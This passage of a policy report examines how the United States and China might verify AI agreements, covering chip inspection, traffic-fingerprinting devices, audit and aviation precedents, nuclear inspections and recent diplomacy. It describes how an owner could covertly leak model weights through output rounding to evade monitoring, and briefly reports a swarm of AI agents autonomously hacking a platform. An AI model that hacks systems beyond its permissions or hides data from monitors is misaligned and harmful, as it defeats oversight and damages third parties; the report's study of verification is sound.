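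A published design helps only if the factory follows it. To check this, inspectors could pick finished chips at random, strip them down layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. The semiconductor industry already does this to investigate faults and patent disputes. If somebody had altered 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. Destroying 300 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $9 million.

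Examining the chips would be difficult because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features measured in nanometres. Inspectors could save time by scanning only the security module, or by examining different layers on different copies of the chip at the same time. They would probably miss a few altered chips sent to one important site. Comparing a chip with its design also wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the design itself, because every chip would match. Researchers still need reliable ways to compare scans with designs at this scale.

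Separate monitoring devices avoid the need to trust the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a design in which the inspecting country's processor computes fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a data centre. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the owner can confirm that the inspectors receive only fingerprints.

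The device also overwrites parts of each data packet where the owner could hide a message. Some of the replacement values have to be random, but whoever chose them could also hide a message in them. Each country's machine therefore commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two so that neither country can control the result.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's own answers. Small rounding differences would let a dishonest owner hide about 0.1 bits in each token without failing a re-run. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would stop most of this leak, and DeepSeek has published software for doing so. The device exists only as a design. Its inventors expect a demonstration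 to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the data centre had no other way to communicate.

Inspectors would also need trusted chips to re-run calculations. Baker and colleagues suggest the inspecting country supply and operate them while the other country controls what leaves the building. China could bring Huawei chips to check an American training run, but they would round numbers differently from Nvidia's. Chinese inspectors could imitate Nvidia's arithmetic in software, which researchers have done for individual parts of a chip but not for a whole AI system. Or they could use Nvidia chips and monitor the cables instead of trusting the chips.

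Older chips are another source of trustworthy processors, since nobody could have rigged them to cheat on an agreement that didn't yet exist. In 2019, Princeton researchers Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a device for checking nuclear warheads that used the 6502, a processor from 1975 with only a few thousand transistors. Both countries could buy copies second-hand and inspect them under a microscope.

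The 6502 chip performs about a million steps a second, so it couldn't fingerprint the traffic on even a single fast data-centre cable, which can carry 12.5 billion bytes a second. It could hold keys or draw the random numbers that decide which records inspectors open. An AI chip from 2020 would be fast enough to re-run small samples, and it predates the American export controls of 2022. But it would still be an American design, and an intelligence agency could have wanted a backdoor in it for other reasons.

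## When have rival states accepted each other's inspectors?

The United States and China already inspect some of each other's sensitive work. American inspectors read the files of Chinese companies' auditors, and each country's aviation authority accepts part of the other's safety checks. Both arrangements have lasted through years of worsening relations. Washington and Moscow took decades to agree on inspections of nuclear weapons, and Russia has since ended them.

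### The audit agreement of 2022

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting failures at Enron and WorldCom, inspects those auditors by reading their working papers, which record how they tested a company's figures. The board inspects auditors in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China kept it out for years. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission restricted access to the papers, citing national security. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) reports that a trial programme began in 2016 but soon stalled because the board found the access inadequate.

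Congress strengthened the PCAOB's position in 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act barred companies from trading on American markets if Chinese authorities obstructed inspections of their auditors for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies, worth about $1.3 trillion in total, traded on those markets. The board found in 2021 that China was obstructing inspections, which started the three-year count, and in August 2022 it signed an agreement with the Chinese regulator and finance ministry.

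Neither government has published the agreement, reportedly because Beijing asked for secrecy, and their summaries differ. According to the American summary, the PCAOB alone chooses which audits to inspect, sees every paper without redactions and can interview anyone involved. According to the Chinese summary, Chinese officials hand over the papers and take part in the interviews, and the Americans work from Hong Kong. Most of these claims are compatible. The Chinese side also calls the cooperation reciprocal, and Zou (2022) reports that each country may inspect audit firms in the other. The United States gives up little by allowing this, since American companies don't list on mainland exchanges.

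Under the agreement, the auditor gives its papers to the Chinese regulator, which passes them to the Americans. This deals with the approval that China's Data Security Law requires. For "restricted data", such as personal information, inspectors use a "view only" procedure, although the American side says inspectors can still keep what they need.

China's best protection may come before inspectors see an auditor's files. Hogan Lovells' *New audit agreement reached by China and U.S* points out that the Chinese regulator holds listed companies responsible for guarding state secrets, so some information may never reach those files. China could also withdraw its most sensitive companies from U.S. exchanges. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-controlled companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

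The board then tested the agreement. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), more than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) Hong Kong. They examined eight audits, including types that China had previously withheld. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day, they added another audit. They asked for copies of documents in two batches to see whether Chinese officials would meet both deadlines, and the officials did. In December 2022 the board declared that it had complete access.

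The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong, as Thomson Reuters' *U.S. Inspections Show Unacceptable Rates of Problems* reports. Such a deficiency means the auditor gathered too little evidence to support its opinion. It doesn't mean the company's accounts were false. The PCAOB's chair told investors that such rates were "not unexpected" in places inspected for the first time, according to CNN (2023). Eight audits, chosen partly for their risk, are weak evidence about Chinese auditing in general. But the inspectors would presumably have found fewer deficiencies if Beijing had been showing them only clean files.

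Inspections have continued every year since. In 2023 the board fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests. *Financial Statement Auditors*, a PCAOB board member's speech from September 2025, reports critical findings at every Chinese and Hong Kong firm inspected so far. It also describes how companies can get around the 2022 agreement by using auditors outside China, which the agreement doesn't cover. About 70 mainland companies had listed in the United States that year, and most used such auditors.

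American critics doubt that the access is complete. Two Republican lawmakers say the agreement lets the Chinese government withhold information from investors (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Scott Demand Answers from SEC and PCAOB*). In February 2026 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission said new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). Outsiders can't tell who is right without the text of the agreement.

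The PCAOB's inspections, which began in Hong Kong, have nevertheless expanded to mainland China. In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). It was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board since the agreement took effect.

### Aircraft certification

An airliner can't carry passengers until an aviation authority has approved its design, and repeating all the tests in every country would take years. The United States and China signed an aviation safety agreement in 2005, and in 2017 they signed detailed procedures for applying it. Each authority can now build on the other's completed approvals, according to the announcement reprinted by HeliHub (2017).

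When a Chinese maker wants to sell an aircraft in America, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the Chinese certificate rather than accepting it automatically. The depth of the review depends partly on how much the FAA trusts the Chinese authority's work on each subject. The FAA's *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* lists the subjects on which it wants more assurance. The FAA could, for example, accept China's fire tests on the seats but examine the flight controls itself. Governments could treat products containing AI the same way, instead of accepting or refusing all of another country's tests.

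Manufacturers' secrets are less of an obstacle here because a manufacturer applies voluntarily and submits evidence only about the product it wants to sell, so nobody has to open a military factory to inspectors.

Trade interests have strained the arrangement. China had developed an industry of companies that made replacement parts independently of the aircraft's manufacturer, and it wanted the FAA to accept those parts. Aviation Maintenance Magazine reports that negotiators added this request to the talks on the 2017 procedures, which also changed the range of American replacement parts that could be sold in China.

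The worst strain came from a failure of American certification. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software had pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor readings. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing, and Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had deceived the agency about the software. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. The delay was due partly to safety concerns and perhaps partly to the trade dispute.

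China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 without American certification. During the tariff dispute of 2025, Beijing reportedly told Chinese airlines to stop accepting Boeing aircraft, and Washington suspended exports of engine technology for the C919. Both governments reversed these measures within a few months. Neither withdrew from the safety agreement, but their technical cooperation couldn't keep trade open when they wanted to use it to put pressure on each other.

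### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was willing to allow three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and Moscow feared that they would spy. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

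Experts could not have settled whether three inspections were enough, because the answer depended on how many secret tests it would take to matter. If the Soviet Union had 100 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors picked among them at random, three inspections would have a 3% chance of catching a single secret test and seven would have a 7% chance, so neither number would be much use. If there were ten secret tests, the chance of catching at least one would be about 27% with three inspections and 53% with seven. Real inspectors would improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

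The governments also disagreed about how inspections would work, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where verifying a ban required inspectors. Both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

Daley thinks limits on AI could fail in a similar way. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. Opponents of a test ban emphasised that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible but hard to do without leaving other evidence. Opponents of a compute limit could similarly point to hidden data centres and treat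 each conceivable evasion as proof that verification is impossible.

Scientists made more progress than diplomats on monitoring nuclear tests. In 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods, many of which became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty allows on-site inspections but has never entered into force.

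By then the two countries had also agreed to inspect each other's missile sites. Inspections continued for decades under later treaties, most recently New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, until a dispute over another issue disrupted them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) recount in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next February, citing Western support for Ukraine. New START expired in February 2026.

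### A device that answers yes or no

Missile inspectors could count weapons without learning how they worked. Checking that a country has dismantled a warhead is harder, because the inspector needs to know that a container holds a real warhead and not a dummy. A radiation detector could help, since plutonium emits gamma rays whose energies show which isotopes are present. But a full measurement would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design.

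An information barrier solves this by putting the detector and a simple computer in a sealed, shielded box. Weapons plutonium contains relatively little of the isotope plutonium-240, so the computer might check whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 1 to 10. The box shows a green light for yes or a red light for no, then erases the measurement. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a system that ran six checks of this kind on a real, classified weapon component.

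The warhead's owner has to be sure that the box leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that it doesn't show green whatever is inside. Both want simple parts and no outside connections. They can test the box on samples with known contents, and they can build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose some at random to take apart at home. Britain and Norway began working on a joint version in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain could not share design secrets with it, so in an early exercise they used a radioactive cobalt source in place of a warhead.

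Countries have shown that such devices can work but have never used one to verify the dismantling of warheads under a treaty. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed the idea together from 1996 to 2002 but did not put it into practice.

The zero-knowledge proofs and traffic fingerprints that researchers propose for AI have the same purpose, which is to let an inspector learn the answer to one question and nothing else. Daley calls this property "filterability", and adds that the inspected country should be able to check what the equipment collected and kept. He regards it as conjecture whether monitoring of frontier computing could achieve this against a determined state. Plutonium is also easier to inspect in one way, because its owner can't make it emit different gamma rays, whereas the owner of a data centre may be able to change what its computers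 report. That is a reason to favour outside measurements, such as a chip's electricity use.

### The weapons laboratories

In the mid-1990s, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began working with their counterparts at the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The two sides discussed how to verify arms-control agreements and how to guard and account for nuclear material. To protect secrets, they discussed only unclassified subjects and avoided weapon design. In 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing.

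Allegations of spying ended the programme. In May 1999 a US House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. Los Alamos had already dismissed one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling classified information, but he pleaded guilty to only one, and the judge apologised for the way the government had detained him. Scholars at Stanford published a critique disputing much of the Cox report's evidence, but by then the exchanges had become politically impossible in Washington. Beijing also had reason to stop them, because American aircraft had bombed its embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, and it suspended talks on arms control.

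Civilian agencies later resumed some of the work, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre in Beijing. The laboratory programme did not return. It had lasted only a few years, which was too short to produce verification equipment that both governments trusted.

### Which conditions hold for AI

The prospect of a large commercial loss seems to matter most in keeping inspections going. American inspectors still work in Shanghai, and the aviation agreement still stands, because companies on at least one side would otherwise lose a valuable market. The nuclear inspections had no such commercial support, but they also involved far more dangerous secrets, so trade may not explain the whole difference.

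Makers of AI-embedded products have the same incentive as the companies listed in New York, but only if passing an inspection lets them sell. Chinese companies whose auditors cooperated could keep their listings. But passing an inspection can't currently exempt a Chinese carmaker, however honest, from an American rule that excludes it because of who owns it. The incentive is weaker still for frontier developers, since a laboratory that believes secrecy gives it a decisive advantage may accept the loss of foreign customers. Daley proposes suspending market access as one penalty for breaking a monitoring agreement, but he doubts that a country with a large and lasting lead would join one.

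The two governments could ask narrow questions about AI, such as how much computing a training run used, but they have no equivalent of the green light for whether a model is safe.

A neutral location seems less important than one might expect, since Hong Kong is Chinese territory and the inspectors eventually moved to the mainland. For AI, who controls the computer on which inspectors read the files would matter more than which city it is in.

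Reciprocity depends on what each side wants. The audit agreement could be one-sided in practice because Chinese companies wanted American money. A limit on frontier AI would restrict both countries, so each would have to admit the other's inspectors or equipment. The United States has allowed this at a private company before. From 1988, under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors monitored a missile plant in Utah owned by the defence contractor Hercules.

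Joint technical work could start now, but it can't take 20 years. Daley suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese, American and European authors, also discuss how to do research that both countries would trust. The history of the laboratories suggests agreeing in advance on what scientists may share and keeping a record of it, so that a later accusation of spying is easier to answer.

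AI differs from all these cases because software is easy to copy. Inspectors can count missiles, and a destroyed missile stays destroyed, but a developer can copy a model's weights in minutes and hide them on a drive. Inspectors therefore need to detect a forbidden training run before it ends. The PCAOB could work slowly. It published its first Chinese findings in May 2023, on audits of accounts from about 2021. A similar delay would make a warning about a frontier model useless.

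Private ownership makes access harder to negotiate too, because inspections would put companies' own secrets at risk. The United States rejected one proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons partly to protect proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues. Private ownership needn't prevent access, since Boeing and the audit firms are also private. But the government can make those companies cooperate because they need a regulator's approval to do business, whereas an American developer needs no such approval to train a model.

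Finally, AI software can change every week. Dangerous software got through certification on the 737 MAX, even though aviation changes slowly. Audit inspection offers a better model for fast-changing products. The PCAOB checks a sample of an auditor's work rather than approving each company's accounts. It looks for weaknesses in the firm's methods and gives the firm 12 months to correct problems in its quality control. Inspectors could examine an AI developer's testing in the same way, without approving every new version. This would work better for detecting carelessness than concealment. The PCAOB can choose from a complete list of audits because every listed company publishes its accounts and names its auditor, but a government training a secret model would leave it off any list it gave inspectors.

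## What have the two governments agreed, and what stands in the way?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI, to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They haven't agreed to limit any AI model, and neither has offered to let the other check anything. One reason is that an inspector who sees enough to reassure one government may learn secrets that endanger the other. Another is that the United States wants to keep its lead in AI while China is trying to catch up.

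### The official record

Each government writes its own account of a meeting, and a promise is weaker if only one account includes it.

| Meeting | In both accounts | Only in the American account | Only in the Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials exchanged views on AI risks | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Protest against American restrictions on Chinese AI |
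| Lima, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will hold talks on AI | A protocol to keep AI models from nonstate actors | – |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Agreement to call AI "super intelligence" | – |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People should stay in control, in different words | No major military operation without a human involved | Closer coordination on AI safety risks |

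The Lima statement by Presidents Biden and Xi is the firmest of these commitments. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, point out that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought it unwise to let AI decide whether to wage nuclear war, so they negotiated only when and how to say so. Nobody can verify the promise, but a government would gain little by secretly breaking it.

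Trump and Xi promised at their May 2026 meeting to hold talks on AI. The talks began in September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. They were the first official discussions devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, according to Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*.

After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments published nearly identical sentences about AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses "by November 2026" and replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

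The White House says both sides agreed to use the new term "superintelligence", but Xinhua's list uses only "AI". Asked about this, China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the American wording (赵, 2026, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while the American government now applies it to AI in general, so officials could later disagree about which accidents count as "SI incidents".

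The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 differ more. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The English version omits this, and neither version mentions military AI.

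Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had reached an agreement on that subject. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first rule but might comply with the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by late November how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

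### Inspection that reveals secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals keep arming, even when both would save money by agreeing to stop, because monitoring is difficult. A government will hold back only if it can see that its rival is doing the same, but monitoring the rival's weapons programme may also show it where the rival is weak and what to attack. Rivals can reach a deal only if some level of monitoring would reassure one side without threatening the other.

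This can prevent an agreement that both governments want. If access were scored from 0 to 10, for example, American officials might need at least 6 to rule out a secret training run, while Chinese officials might think anything above 4 would expose their military research. No level of access would satisfy both. Raising the penalty for cheating or improving relations between the leaders might shift those limits a little, but a tool that let American officials rule out a secret run with access at level 3 would remove the problem.

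Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the rivalries between the world wars and in the Cold War, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Saddam Hussein had destroyed most of his banned weapons but still obstructed inspectors, partly because full openness would have shown his enemies how weak he was and helped them to target him. American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on his government. The theory also fits the agreements that worked. For example, satellites could count missile silos without showing how the missiles inside were built.

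The theory is harder to use as a forecast, because nobody can measure in advance how much access a government needs or can tolerate. A government that simply wants to keep racing can also claim that inspection would endanger it.

AI seems likely to be a hard case for arms control. Unlike an inspector who counts missiles, one who learns a better method for training AI can take it home and use it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is most difficult when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is spread throughout the economy. Both are true of AI. A data centre that trains a military model may also serve banks and hospitals, and an inspection would put their secrets at risk.

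Access is difficult even when an American company invites in an American evaluator. In its review of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. This closely resembles Coe and Vaynman's problem, because the evidence that would best convince an outsider was also the most useful to a competitor.

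The best reply is that inspectors can ask narrower questions. A count of operations or a fingerprint of recorded traffic reveals much less than a tour of the laboratory, which is why so much verification research concerns such tools. METR's review is also somewhat encouraging, since METR reached a conclusion and was free to criticise the company. Each country might let its own evaluator see everything but publish only its findings, while the other country examined the evaluator's methods. That would work only for questions on which each government was willing to believe the other country's evaluator.

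### How confident a government would have to be

A simple game shows why good intentions on both sides might not be enough. In it, each government either restrains its AI development or races, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one government's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

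Mutual restraint has the highest payoff because both governments avoid an accident with a rushed system. A government that races alone gains a lead but still risks an accident, so its payoff is 3. If both race, each gets 2, and a government that holds back while its rival races gets 0.

Let p be the probability that the other government restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is the better choice when 4p is greater than p + 2, so p must exceed two thirds. If each government is 60% confident in the other, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 4 from mutual restraint.

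The payoffs are invented, but they show what determines how confident a government must be that its rival will restrain before it does so itself. A government that restrains while its rival races loses 2 compared with racing, while one that restrains alongside its rival gains 1. The required confidence is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 2/3. It rises if the fear of falling behind grows and nothing else changes.

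Monitoring lowers the confidence a government needs in its rival's restraint before restraint is its own better choice. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of detecting that its rival is racing, early enough to start racing too and get a payoff of 2 instead of 0. Restraint against a racing rival is then worth 1 on average, and restraint is the better choice whenever confidence exceeds one half. With a 90% chance of detection, confidence of just over one sixth is enough. So verification can be valuable without being perfect or producing trust in any ordinary sense. But it has to work quickly, because a government that detects racing too late to respond still gets 0.

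### A lead that one country wants to keep

The game assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to winning the race. American officials don't always talk that way. Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In November he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails at the September summit because he wanted to preserve that lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay calling for a slowdown that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Beijing objects to measures that would stop it from catching up.

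If a government expects 5 from racing alone instead of 3, it does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival restrains itself, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Only the prospect of getting caught changes this, however much the government trusts its rival. If the rival has a 50% chance of noticing and joining the race, cheating yields an average of 3.5, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint.

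The form of a limit also matters. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, and both countries agree to spend three months testing any model that passes a certain level of ability. Each developer waits three months after reaching that level, so the American lead remains eight months. Under a fixed ceiling on ability, the American developer would stop at the ceiling and the Chinese developer would catch up. Washington should therefore find delays easier to accept than ceilings, while Beijing should find ceilings easier to accept.

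Delay is the more realistic starting point, because any arrangement needs the leading country's agreement. But Beijing would have to accept an arrangement that keeps it behind, and Washington would have to believe that the Chinese developer would wait when its turn came. If the developer didn't wait, the US lead would shrink to five months.

### Accusations of copying

On September 8, 2026, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the agencies thought this had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness" and that China called the accusation groundless.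 Accusing the Chinese government of knowing about the copying is a weaker charge than accusing it of directing the copying, but it still makes any exchange of technical information awkward. An American official who proposed sharing test methods with Chinese experts would have to explain why this wouldn't help the same companies.

Copying is also a reason for safety talks. A company that trains a model on another model's answers may gain many of the original's abilities without its filters and monitoring. If the American agencies are right, powerful abilities are spreading to developers whose safeguards Washington doesn't control, so the United States would benefit from better testing in China. George Chen, of the American consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that distillation could wait for later meetings, after the two sides had built some trust.

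### The fear of containment

Many people in China suspect that American proposals for AI safety are a way to slow their country down. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared losing, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected American controls to tighten anyway. When asked on November 16 about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that nobody should form "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI (第一财经, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理*, 2026).

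On the same day, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which did little to calm such suspicions. American officials see no contradiction in limiting China's computing power while discussing AI accidents with it. But a Chinese official might reasonably ask whether a compute limit that China agreed to would be a safety measure or an export control.

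One good answer would be for every safety rule to bind American developers in the same words and for Chinese experts to help write it. China's public position leaves room for this. A commentary after the September summit, 中国经济网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), criticised technology and trade barriers but welcomed the dialogue as a regular platform for managing risks and suggested joint work on risk assessment. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that a notification system wouldn't require "strategic mutual trust" first, because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. This matters because Xiao, at the same university, said that Chinese diplomats often want trust before they cooperate.

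### Tariffs, chips and Taiwan

The same people negotiate AI and trade. In New York, Bessent discussed the incident channel with He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles China's economic talks. The September outcomes also list AI alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods from each country. A dispute over chips or farm goods could therefore stop the AI talks, as new tariffs held up the sale of TikTok in April 2025.

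A worse precedent is China's suspension of other talks with the United States because of Taiwan. It suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island, and arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* observes that Beijing treated the earlier AI talks rather like climate talks, as a "cooperation pillar" of the wider relationship, while Washington treated them as a matter of security and technology. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen, in the same meeting at which he called for coordination on AI.

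MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls on technology exports to China but also wants safety talks that exclude them. Since a supporter of tighter controls accepts the separation, it isn't merely a concession to Beijing.

But linking AI talks to trade may help. Both leaders want results on trade more than on any other subject, and trade talks involve officials who can get decisions made. A reasonable compromise would be to launch the AI work at the leaders' meetings and then hand it to a technical group that meets on fixed dates, whatever happens to tariffs. The incident channel needs this protection most, since the two governments are most likely to need the channel when relations are bad.

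### The wrong people in the room

Brookings describes the 2024 Geneva meeting as a mismatch. Washington sent technical experts led by two officials from the White House and State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation turned to trade and politics. MacCarthy and Schonander feared the new talks would go the same way because of a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. According to 杨 and 王, Cai attended the Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi.

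The contrast may be somewhat overdrawn. Geopolitechs reports that China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator took part in the earlier talks as supporting agencies, so some people with relevant knowledge were involved even if diplomats did most of the talking. Senior officials are useful too, because an engineer can explain how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge but can't promise that her government will answer a call. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst cited by MacCarthy and Schonander, makes a similar point, that a senior Chinese official would help only if both countries also brought experts in cyber security, intelligence and AI.

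### Companies that neither government fully directs

A company will usually know about an AI accident before any government does. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents autonomously hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If a similar swarm broke into a hospital network in Chengdu, Chinese investigators might see an attack from American computers while the White House knew nothing. To inform the White House, OpenAI would have to notice the break-in, work out what had happened and decide to report it, quite possibly against its lawyers' advice.

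Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks a notification system is easily achievable but doubts that the governments will use it well. Lim and Kok also see the absence of private companies as a gap in the plan. Chinese firms answer to the state more directly than American ones, but officials may still not know what happens inside every laboratory, and managers may be slow to report embarrassing failures.

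National law can fill part of this gap without a treaty. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber security incident. Fifteen days would be far too slow in a crisis between the two governments. For the channel to work, both countries would need a short deadline for incidents that could affect the other, and some legal protection for companies that report promptly.

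### Four modest designs

The proposals closest to what the two governments have already agreed are much more modest than a limit on frontier AI. They differ mainly in how much each country would have to rely on the other.

Incident notification would require the least from the two governments. Sun suggests that each government name a point of contact, agree on a classification of incidents and settle emergency procedures in advance. None of this is public yet, and Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In the Chengdu example, a useful first message would state that the intrusion was accidental, list the addresses the agents were using and give the time by which their developer expected to stop them. The Chinese government couldn't verify that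 the intrusion was accidental, but it could check the addresses and the time within hours, and if they were accurate, the claim of an accident would be more believable.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether such a message would arrive. American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The two militaries have since agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's September list. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments want to speed up that work.

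The rules for reporting nuclear accidents are a better model. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Within five months governments drafted a convention on early notification, which the United States and China both joined. It requires a country to report the time, place and nature of an accident whose radiation could harm its neighbours. An AI accident may leave no equivalent of fallout for a neighbour to detect, so a government would find it easier to stay silent.

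Parallel safety work, a phrase from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, means that each country tests its models and improves its safeguards in its own interest, and tells the other what it is doing. This requires no bargain and no confidence in the other government, because each country benefits from its own steps even if the other does nothing. That makes the approach robust, but it also limits it to measures that barely slow a country in the race. A government wouldn't hold back its best model for six months on this basis alone.

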